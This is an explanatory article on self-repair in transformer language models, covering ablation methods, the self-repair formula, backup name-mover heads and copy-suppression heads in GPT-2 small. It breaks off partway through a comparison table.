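# Self-repair in language models: backup heads, the Hydra effect and whether compensation shows a purpose

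## What ablation measures and how self-repair is defined

Self-repair occurs when researchers disable one part of a trained large language model while it processes a text, and parts later in the computation change their outputs in a way that makes up for some of what the disabled part contributed. The model often still gives the same answer. Researchers first described the effect in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, where they found what they called "backup" heads. Later work found similar effects in larger models and gave them other names.

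Self-repair is studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field concerned with what the individual parts of a neural network compute. One of the field's standard tests is to disable, or ablate, a part and conclude that it mattered if the answer gets worse. Self-repair makes this test less reliable, because removing a part that matters a good deal can still have little effect on the answer. It also raises a more philosophical question, since words like "backup", "compensate" and "repair" suggest that the network is trying to achieve something. Both problems depend on a single measured quantity, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how a language model arrives at a word.

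### From a prompt to a logit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), a study of factual recall mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, uses the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" alone into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector.

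The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

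Layers are of two kinds, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the current token position and earlier ones and adds the result to the current position, which mainly serves to move information between tokens. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small and 11,008 in Llama-7B). Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on what the stream contains. Heads, MLP layers and single neurons all count as components here because each adds its output to the residual stream.

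The model answers the Colosseum prompt in roughly two stages. Early MLP layers add facts about the Colosseum to the stream at the last token of its name, before the model has processed the words "country of". Later, at the final token "of", several sorts of component contribute to the answer. Subject heads, as Chughtai and his co-authors call them, bring over attributes of the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, even when the question is about something else. Relation heads draw on the word "country" and favour many countries, including Italy and Spain. Some heads do both. The late MLP layers also favour many countries, with no preference for the right one. Most of these contributions could not determine the answer alone, but they overlap on "Italy", which therefore has the highest total.

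Two steps remain before the sum becomes a prediction. The first is normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size. In the version called RMSNorm that measure is

S = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d),

where z₁ to z_d are the entries of the stream at that position. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average entry first. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The second step multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token, its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

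Because the stream is a sum, the logit is one too. Write C₁ to Cₙ for the outputs of all the components at the final position (counting the original token vector as one of them) and w for the row that belongs to "Italy". Apart from a constant, and with the fixed scaling weights of the normalisation step absorbed into w,

logit(Italy) = (w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ) / S.

Each term is one component's own contribution to the answer, but S depends on all the components together. Removing one component therefore rescales the contributions of all the others, and this rescaling alone can produce some self-repair.

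### Three ways of disabling a component

Ablating a component means running the model as usual but replacing that component's output. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a transformer has no null value to mark a component's output as absent, so researchers commonly choose among three substitutes.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the same component's output on a different prompt. Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which means overwriting internal values in one run with values from another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

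None of the three replacements is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. If part of a head's output is roughly the same on every prompt, later layers may depend on that part, and zeroing the head removes it too. The mean keeps the constant part, but an average of many outputs may be a vector that no actual prompt would produce. A resampled output is one the head does produce, but for a different prompt. If that prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, a subject head would add a push towards "France" in a sentence about the Colosseum.

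In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that ablation does harm. Deletion removes the component's information about the prompt, and this is the harm researchers want to measure. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the rest of the network treat the prompt as a different one, or put it in a state that never came up in training. To see how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that harmed the model's predictions least. Such a constant carries no information about the prompt either, so any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing. They tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation,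 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

So, at least on that task, most of the effect an ordinary ablation measures may come from the replacement and not from the loss of the component. Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is, while self-repair makes it look less important, and both can occur in the same experiment.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

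The formal definitions come from the study of cause and effect, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets them out for language models. Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal analysis because researchers know every step of the computation and can overwrite any value in it.

Suppose a head at the final position of the Colosseum prompt normally outputs z, and an ablation changes this to z′. The total effect is the change in the logit of "Italy" when the head outputs z′ and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change when the head outputs z′ but all other components keep their outputs from the original run, so that only the head's own term in the sum can change. The indirect effect is the change when the head still outputs z but the other components take the values they would have under ablation.

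The term "direct effect" is slightly ambiguous. It often refers to the head's own term in the sum, w·C/S, when nothing is ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024) use it this way in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, and write ΔDE for the change in that term when they ablate the head. Both teams hold S at its original value when they compute direct effects, since otherwise the terms would not simply add up.

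A component can be very important and still have no direct effect. For example, the early MLP layers that add facts at the "Colosseum" token write to a different position from the one where the answer appears, and only an attention head can carry their contribution across. By contrast, a late head at "of" has few components after it, and most of its influence goes straight into the logit.

McGrath and his colleagues explain why one would expect the total effect of ablating a component to be at least as large as the component's direct effect. Ablation removes the component's own contribution to the answer, and it may also break later components that relied on its output, which would add to the damage.

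The argument assumes that later components can only do worse when their input changes. This isn't guaranteed, because the logit is a sum and its other terms can rise as well as fall. McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects in a model with 7 billion parameters and found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers.

### The self-repair formula

Rushing and Nanda turn the gap between the two effects into a number:

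self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token when a head is ablated and the rest of the network responds. If nothing later in the network depended on the head, this change would equal the change in the head's own direct effect, and self-repair would be zero. Self-repair equals the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus the contribution from the change in the normalisation factor.

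In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. They use resample ablation, with the replacement drawn from unrelated text, so the head's new output has almost no bearing on that token. Its direct effect falls to about zero, which makes ΔDE about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the amount restored by changes elsewhere in the model.

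The number can also be negative, and its sign is easy to misread. The second row below is Rushing and Nanda's example; the other rows use made-up figures.

| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Later changes were absent or cancelled out |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Later changes made up 0.3 of the loss |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Later changes more than made up the loss |
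| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components did worse as well |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | The head had been lowering the logit, and later changes kept most of the reduction |

The fourth row shows the outcome that everyone originally expected. Rushing and Nanda call it downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair. The last row has the same value of −0.3 but nearly the opposite meaning. The head had been lowering the correct token's logit, so removing it should have raised the logit by 0.5, but the logit rose by only 0.2. A self-repair value therefore means little without the sign of the head's direct effect.

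The formula also can't detect self-repair of a component's indirect effects. For example, the early MLP layers at the "Colosseum" token have no direct effect on the answer, so their ΔDE is zero. If ablating them ruins the prediction, the formula gives a large negative number. If later layers rebuild the missing facts by another route, it gives a number close to zero, the same result as if the early layers had never mattered. Rushing and Nanda list the restriction to direct effects as a strong limitation of their work. The measure works well enough for late heads that write straight to the answer, and most of the known cases involve such heads.

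### Two readings of one number

In all these experiments the weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states that it studies "frozen" transformers. The researcher runs the same network on the same prompt twice, once untouched and once with an output overwritten. The network learns nothing between the runs, so "repair" here does not mean mending a damaged part. Each later component computes the same function as before on a different input, and the original behaviour returns once the researcher stops overwriting the output.

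A toy model by McGrath and his colleagues shows that very different functions can produce the same self-repair measurement. An input u sets an early part x, which normally equals u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u), where f stands for everything that comes later. In one version f = −x, so the later part cancels the earlier one and the output is always zero. In the other, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both versions, so by the formula both show complete self-repair, of size u. Only the second looks like a backup that takes over when the earlier part fails, because in the first the output was already zero before x was changed.

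One could read a high self-repair score as a sign that the network acts to preserve its answer, and much of the vocabulary suggests this reading. McGrath and his colleagues wrote of "actively self-repairing computations", and Gong and his colleagues describe dormant backups that an ablation can activate. Rushing and Nanda recall that when they first found the effect, they assumed the models were doing it intentionally. Frozen weights do not rule this out, since a thermostat's wiring is also fixed and people still say, with some justification, that it keeps a room at 20 degrees. If the reading is right, the response should depend on whether the damage threatens the answer, and different kinds of damage should produce different responses that all preserve the answer. Whether even that would amount to having a goal depends on what a goal is, and philosophers disagree about that.

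The same score could also arise without any goal, if the remaining parts follow fixed rules and the sum of their outputs happens to change little. A neuron that always subtracts some fraction of what an earlier head adds will subtract less when the head adds nothing, so the logit will fall by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda came to suspect that self-repair might be a by-product of some other mechanism. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why the usual experiment, a single ablation, cannot show whether a component switches on only after the damage or was responding in proportion to its input all along. It gives one point on the component's response curve, and both kinds of curve can pass through that point. Telling them apart requires disturbances of several sizes or direct study of the mechanism.

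## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

The word "backup" comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small performs one task. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Li and Janson used the same task in their comparison of ablation methods.

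Researchers usually measure performance on IOI by the logit difference, or margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the subject's name. A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability. Wang and his co-authors built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time.

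### How the circuit finds the name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. One set of weights determines where a head attends, by comparing a vector computed at the current token (the query) with vectors computed at earlier tokens (the keys). A separate set determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. A change in the residual stream can therefore alter where a head attends without changing its copying rule.

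The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads and starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads such as 0.1 and 3.0 attend from there to the first "John" and output its position. Induction heads, mainly 5.5 and 6.9, get the same information indirectly. Earlier heads have already copied information about "John" onto the token just after the first "John", and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to that token. It was surprising that induction heads are used here to indicate a position, because in other contexts they help to continue a repeated pattern.

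Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) then bring this information to the last token, "to", where the model has to make its prediction. The S stands for subject. Their output changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John". It contains two signals, one for where the first "John" stands and one for which name to avoid. By inserting outputs from altered sentences, Wang and his co-authors found that the logit difference was roughly

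2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal,

where each signal is 1 if unaltered and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it belongs to an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, which means that the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Three name-mover heads, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, perform the last step. They attend from "to" mainly to "Mary" and copy that name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's copying weights to a range of name tokens. The input name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, which reduces the logit difference.

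### Removing all three name movers

Most roles in the circuit had several heads, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had overlooked some name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which one. The logit difference fell by only about 5%.

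They then searched the ablated model for heads with a direct effect on the answer, and found that heads with a slight effect before the ablation had become the main contributors. Eight of these belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off that the researchers describe as arbitrary. They named these eight the backup name-mover heads. How far each one resembles a name mover varies a good deal:

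| Heads | Where they attend from the last token | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mainly the right name | The right name, much as a name mover does |
| 10.2, 11.9 | The right name and the first "John" about equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | More to the first "John" | Mainly "John" |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | Against "John", according to the appendix |

Only half of the backup heads look like spare name movers. Head 11.2 mostly copies the wrong name, which should lower the logit difference, but it was included because its effect after the ablation was positive. The main text describes head 9.7 as copying the second "John", which conflicts with the appendix. Wang and his co-authors say they did not investigate this diversity thoroughly.

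A further difficulty is that a head receives nothing from other heads in its own layer or from later layers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so ablating the name movers cannot change what these two heads output. Their measured effect on the answer can grow only because the MLP layers and the normalisation step after them respond differently to the same output. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to the loss of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9, two of the less convincing name movers, can respond to the loss of all three.

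The discovery also changed how Wang and his co-authors tested their circuit. A smaller version without backups or negative heads, which work against the answer, came within 0.1 of the intact model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. The backups looked unnecessary on that test, but the effects of omitting them and the negative heads may partly cancel. The researchers therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compares the results. The smaller circuit did much worse on this test because the whole model still had backups and the circuit had none.

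They could not say how the compensation worked. They guessed that it came from dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

### Where the lost contribution went

In 2026 Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with more detailed measurements. They used one sentence template with 96 prompts in each of four random samples, and replaced the name movers' outputs with zeros. The margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29. They also added up the direct effects of three groups of heads before and after:

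| Group | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The groups do not add up exactly to the margin because MLP layers also contribute. The table shows that the eight backups supplied only about half of the recovery, which the usual account of this experiment leaves out. Gong and his co-authors, for example, write that the margin survives because the backups compensate. The other half came from the remaining heads, which went from reducing the margin to increasing it. The two negative heads probably explain part of that change, since Wang and colleagues had already seen both become less negative after the ablation, with head 10.7 turning positive.

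The backup heads already contributed a total of 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. Before the ablation, head 10.6, a typical case, gave 0.29 of its attention to the right name and contributed 0.07 to the margin. Its contribution rose to 0.21 after the ablation.

The growth in the backups' contribution might not matter, because other components might have filled the gap anyway. Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to respond, so their response did help preserve the answer. But their direct effect had grown by 1.11, about twice that loss, which suggests that other components partly compensated when the backups were held fixed.

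Ablating the groups separately and together also shows this redundancy. Removing the three name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. These total effects alone give no reason to call one group primary and the other backup, although the name movers' direct effect is more than four times as large. Removing all eleven heads reduces the margin by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). About half of the margin still remains, so other heads can also favour the right name.

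The backup heads' response also grows in steps. With no name mover ablated, removing a single backup lowers performance by 0.046 on average. The drop rises to 0.059 with one name mover ablated, 0.083 with two and 0.102 with all three, while randomly chosen heads show no such rise. In a second test, the researchers reduced the outputs of all the name movers by a quarter at a time. The average drop from removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

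The averages do not show the small initial change and later jump one would expect if the backups switched on only when the name movers failed. This does not quite rule out such switching, since eight heads that switched on at different levels of disturbance could also produce a smooth average. Ahmad and colleagues measured heads one by one and found that seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the disturbance. They take this as evidence that these heads were counteracting the signal all along.

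The two papers only partly explain why the drop was 5% in 2022 and 11% in 2026. The difference is small in logits, about 0.18 against 0.28. Part of the percentage gap comes from the different starting points, because a loss of 0.28 would be only 8% of the original 3.56. Results also varied within the later study, where the test with gradually reduced outputs ended at a drop of about 9%. The two teams also used different replacements and different sentences. The 2022 study used 15 templates with the names in either order, while the 2026 study used a single template.

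The choice of replacement could push the result either way. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes its constant part as well as the name, which could do more damage than replacing it with an average. But Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation changes the size of the residual stream more than the other methods do. When the stream shrinks, normalisation scales up whatever is left, which would make the drop smaller. Gong and his co-authors tried other replacements and sentence templates, but they report only how well their method for finding backups worked in each case, not how far the margin fell, so it remains unclear how much each difference contributes.

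### Finding backups by ablating twice

All these measurements start from a list of known backups. Gong and colleagues also developed a method for finding such heads without a list, called conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The user supplies a primary set, here the three name movers. The method then ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already removed, and ranks the heads by how much larger their effect is in the second case.

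In the measurements above, removing the eight backups lowers the margin by 0.30 while the name movers are present and by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 once the name movers are gone, so the effect grows by 0.72. An irrelevant head would have almost no effect in either state, and the effect of a head that matters equally in both would not grow, however important the head was.

The actual score takes in the whole vocabulary and not only the two names. Write z₀ for the logits of the intact model, z_u for the logits with head u ablated, z_P for those with the primary set P ablated, and z_Pu for those with both ablated. Then

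score(u) = E(z_P − z_Pu) − E(z₀ − z_u).

E measures the overall size of the logit changes. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and E is zero for such a change. E can be calculated without labeling the correct answers.

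Gong and his co-authors justify the second ablation with a proof that, for a backup that is completely dormant, measurements on the intact model can be useless. Suppose that q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Let a be the activation of a head b, normally 1, and let the network add

(q + (1 − q)a) · r

to its logits, where r is a fixed vector. A second head n is active to the same degree but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever a is. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and neither does a small change in its activation. The same is true of n. Once the primary set is gone, q is 0 and the bracket equals a, so b supplies the whole of r and ablating it removes r from the logits. Ablating n still does nothing.

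Therefore, a score based only on each head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model cannot distinguish b from n. CoAx can distinguish them because it also uses data from the damaged state. The proof covers only those three kinds of evidence, not a head's weights or where it attends, and the real backups are not fully dormant in any case.

A second proof shows that, before E is applied, the change in u's effect is exactly the sum of all interactions between u and members of the primary set. Two heads interact if ablating both changes the logits by something other than the sum of their separate effects, and larger groups can have interactions that are not present in their pairs. With three name movers, the groups containing u are three pairs, three groups of three and one group of four. CoAx obtains the total without computing the separate terms.

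### How well the ranking works

To test CoAx, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads that are not name movers and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. CoAx reached 0.941, while the best standard score they computed on the intact model, a gradient-based one, reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after the name movers were removed gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the model with and without the name movers.

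To test whether any large disturbance would expose the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in overall effect on the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. To test whether normalisation explained the result, they froze its scaling factor at its value in the intact model. The AUC rose to 0.983, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the growth of the other heads fell.

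CoAx's ranking has an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the eight known backups are among its first eight heads, and six are among its first twenty. This mismatch may be due as much to the list of known backups as to CoAx. When the researchers froze CoAx's top eight heads after ablating the name movers, the margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the official eight. Adding CoAx's eight to a circuit without backups also narrowed the gap between the circuit's response to losing the name movers and the full model's, from 0.47 to 0.24.

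The test is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads by ablating the name movers and seeing which heads then had the largest direct effects, so a method that repeats the ablation has an advantage. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, and drew up a second list without ablating the name movers, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Of the five they found, three were known backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, while measuring the effect of ablating each head alone scored 0.444.

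This check also shows that the blind spot in the first proof is limited. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the last token to the right name gives an AUC of 0.96 on the original eight, without any ablation. This works because researchers already know the attention pattern of a name mover. They would not know which pattern to look for in a task whose circuit nobody has worked out.

CoAx is good at picking out the group of backup heads that Wang and his co-authors named, but much less good at predicting how much a given head contributes to repair. Other sets of heads have no agreed list of backups, so the researchers measured each head's contribution directly: they ablated a primary set, froze one other head at its intact output and recorded the further loss. They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, with three forms of prompt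 for each. This measure correlated positively with the CoAx ranking in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only +0.123 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Even for the name movers it was just +0.204.

The researchers also tested eight other models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads selected by CoAx, and measured the loss on repeated text. The loss averaged 6.7 times what it was when they ablated ten random heads instead of the CoAx selections. Selecting heads with a gradient-based score computed on the intact model gave a slightly higher ratio, 6.86. The result shows that CoAx selects important heads in these models, but not that those heads take over when others fail.

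### Backup heads at work in an undamaged model

The eight heads are called backups because of their effect on IOI sentences after the name movers are ablated. Rushing and Nanda studied the backup heads on a broader range of text and found cases where they move names with nothing ablated. They write that researchers had at first believed name movers and backups were meaningfully different components. The 2022 paper already contained a hint to the contrary. On random sequences of tokens repeated twice, most of the backups raised the logit of the correct next token, as most of the name movers did.

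The model's weights support the same conclusion. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a way to work out what a head does without running the model on any text. The method identified all three name movers as heads that copy names, and found the same ability in some of the heads labeled "backup". An ablation does not have to give these heads the ability to copy names, since they already have it.

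The backup heads seem to contribute so little on IOI because something written to the residual stream after the name movers read it normally keeps them from responding. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, in place of their usual input, the backups began to move names. This indicates that both groups respond to the same information. However, the intervention is drastic, since it amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer between the two groups, and Rushing and Nanda give no figures for it.

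They propose that the stream carries a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers remove this signal when they respond to it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) offers a more specific account, based on how the name movers' weights combine with those of later heads. The name movers' output lowers the attention that backup heads pay to the right name. Without that output, the backups attend to the name more and copy it more strongly. The input swap fits both accounts, because the earlier stream contains the signal but not yet the name movers' output. Neither account requires a backup head to detect that another head has failed.

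When one of two shop assistants is away, the other serves more customers and is in effect her backup, even if the owner never hired him for that purpose. In GPT-2 small, "backup" likewise describes how a head's contribution to one task changes when three particular heads are missing. For heads 9.0 and 9.7, it does not even describe a change in what the head does. Calling a head a backup does not establish what it does on other text, which heads belong in the group, or whether training produced the arrangement because it protects the answer.

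## A head that suppresses copied words

In the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the right name. *Copy Suppression* examines the first head, which it writes as L10H7, on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. There the head mostly lowers the logits of words that the model would otherwise repeat by mistake, so it looks like a defect only if we consider IOI sentences alone. This suppression also produces a good part of the self-repair on IOI, although the mechanism does not depend on whether another component has failed.

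### How "love and love" becomes "love and war"

Copy suppression has three steps. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a word already in the text. Head 10.7 then attends from the last token, "and", to "love". Finally, it writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" with the highest logit. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that the model predicts "love and love" if they ablate the head.

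An IOI sentence triggers the same three steps. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", a word already in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, even though the copied word is correct here.

To check how typical such cases are, the researchers sampled from the 5% of completions that the head affected most, which account for half of its improvement to the model's predictions. All three steps were visible in 80% of the sample. One of the model's ten most likely next tokens at that point already appeared in the text, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

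The head follows the same pattern on meaningless text. When a random sequence of tokens repeats, the head lowers the logit of the correct next token more than any other head in GPT-2 small. On ordinary text, it makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better.

### Evidence from the weights

The researchers also tested the second and third steps without running the model on text. For the third, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a single token, for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.2% in cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention. The head often lowers the logit of a related word even more than that of the token it attends to, for example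 "prison" when it attends to "prisons".

To test the attention step, the researchers built an artificial query from w, the vector that determines a token's logit. Here w stands for a residual stream that predicts only that token. They compared the query with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary, and for 95.7% of tokens the best match was the token itself. Because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to compute logits, a head that simply looks for repeated words might also pass this test, so they tried queries built from tokens' input representations too. The match was then much weaker, so the head seems to respond to predicted words in particular.

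The 76.9% figure comes from a third test, on real text. At each position, the researchers kept only what the head brought over from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. Of that, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token it came from, and they replaced everything else with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using a standard measure called KL divergence. If D_rule is the average shift under this treatment and D_mean the average shift when the head's whole direct contribution is an average, then

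effect explained = 1 − D_rule / D_mean = 76.9%.

Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when the effect is measured by the net change in prediction error instead of KL divergence, but only 45% when it is measured by the absolute size of that change. Many other late heads also kept more than half of their effect when the researchers restricted only the attention or only the output, though head 10.7 had the highest score when they applied both restrictions.

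The test also keeps the head's actual attention weights, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head attends to a predicted word. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the predictions in the residual stream, they preserved 25% of the head's effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token raised this to 61%. They say the project's main weakness is their limited understanding of the head's query input.

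Other models have similar but less clear-cut heads. In GPT-2 Medium, the two strongest heads on the attention test are among the three that act most strongly against the right name on IOI. Weaker examples exist in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for this kind of self-repair. Copying seems to develop before suppression during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found heads in Pythia models that learned to copy a repeated name well before another head learned to suppress it.

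### Nothing left to suppress

Suppose that a copying head adds x to a word's logit and a later suppressor removes 0.7x, so that together they add 0.3x. Ablating the copier takes away its x. But the earlier layers then no longer predict the word, so the suppressor has nothing to lower and its −0.7x disappears as well. The logit falls by only 0.3x, and the formula gives

self-repair = −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x.

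By this measure the network has made up for 70% of the loss, yet the word's logit is exactly what it would be if neither head existed. The suppressor follows the same rule in both runs. It would also write nothing if the copier were intact and the text contained no word to copy.

The same arithmetic applies when the copied word is wrong. If a researcher ablates a component that favours "love" after "All's fair in love and", head 10.7 suppresses "love" less, so the logit of "love" falls by less than the component had added. The formula counts this as self-repair too, even though it keeps the wrong word's logit higher.

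A real head doesn't necessarily remove a constant fraction of what the copier adds. Ahmad and colleagues measured the relation on IOI by shifting the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 step by step from their normal values to their values when the two names are swapped. Head 10.7's contribution changed about seven times as fast as that of any other head they measured, and in the opposite direction to the name movers' signal. The relation was roughly linear, as it was for most of the other heads.

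Suppressors can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a word's logit, it leaves less for head 11.10, one layer later, to suppress. If 10.7 is missing, 11.10 lowers the logit more, which keeps it low. This corresponds to the last row of the table of self-repair values, where the missing component had been lowering a logit.

*Copy Suppression* supports this with an experiment on the head's indirect effect. When the researchers cut off head 10.7's influence on all later components, prediction error rose about twice as much as when they left its connection to 11.10 in place. However, KL divergence hardly differed between the two cases. Ahmad and colleagues also found evidence for this. When they shifted the two name movers alone, head 11.10's response was curved, and a straight line explained only 41% of its variation. When they shifted 10.7 as well, the line explained 97% and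 was nearly four times as steep, because 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached 11.10.

### Where the 39% comes from

To find out how much of the self-repair on IOI comes from the negative heads, the researchers ablated the name movers and compared each later head's direct contribution to the margin before and after. A head's share of the self-repair is

share = (its contribution after − its contribution before) / (the sum of these changes over all later heads).

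The researchers found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total gain across all later heads. If the later heads gained 2.0 in total, for example, the two negative heads gained 0.78. The percentage doesn't measure how much of the name movers' contribution was recovered. It also leaves out changes in MLP layers and normalisation, because the measurements cover only attention heads. The text describes an ablation of all three name movers, while the caption to the results mentions only the two in layer 9. Head 10.7 could respond only to those two either way, since it is in the same layer as the third, 10.0.

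This result may help explain why heads outside the known backups supplied about half of the recovery in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. If the negative heads' share were also 39% there, they would account for about three quarters of that half. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different sentences and may have used different replacements.

Another experiment shows that the name movers cause the negative heads to attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The researchers replaced the name movers' input to these heads with input from sentences containing three unrelated names. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 then attended almost equally to the two names, with differences of 0.08 and 0.0006. A head that lowers both names equally does not change the margin between them, which explains why the suppression disappeared.

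This explanation doesn't account for everything, because a suppressor with nothing to suppress should contribute about zero. Wang and colleagues saw head 10.7's contribution pass zero and begin to favor the right name. That could happen if the head was then lowering "John" more than "Mary", but the attention measurements don't show this.

### What the backup heads do differently

The remaining 61% comes from other heads, including the backup heads. *Copy Suppression* contrasts the backup heads with the negative heads in two ways, shown in the first rows below. The last two rows use made-up figures for a name mover that adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary".

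| | Negative head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
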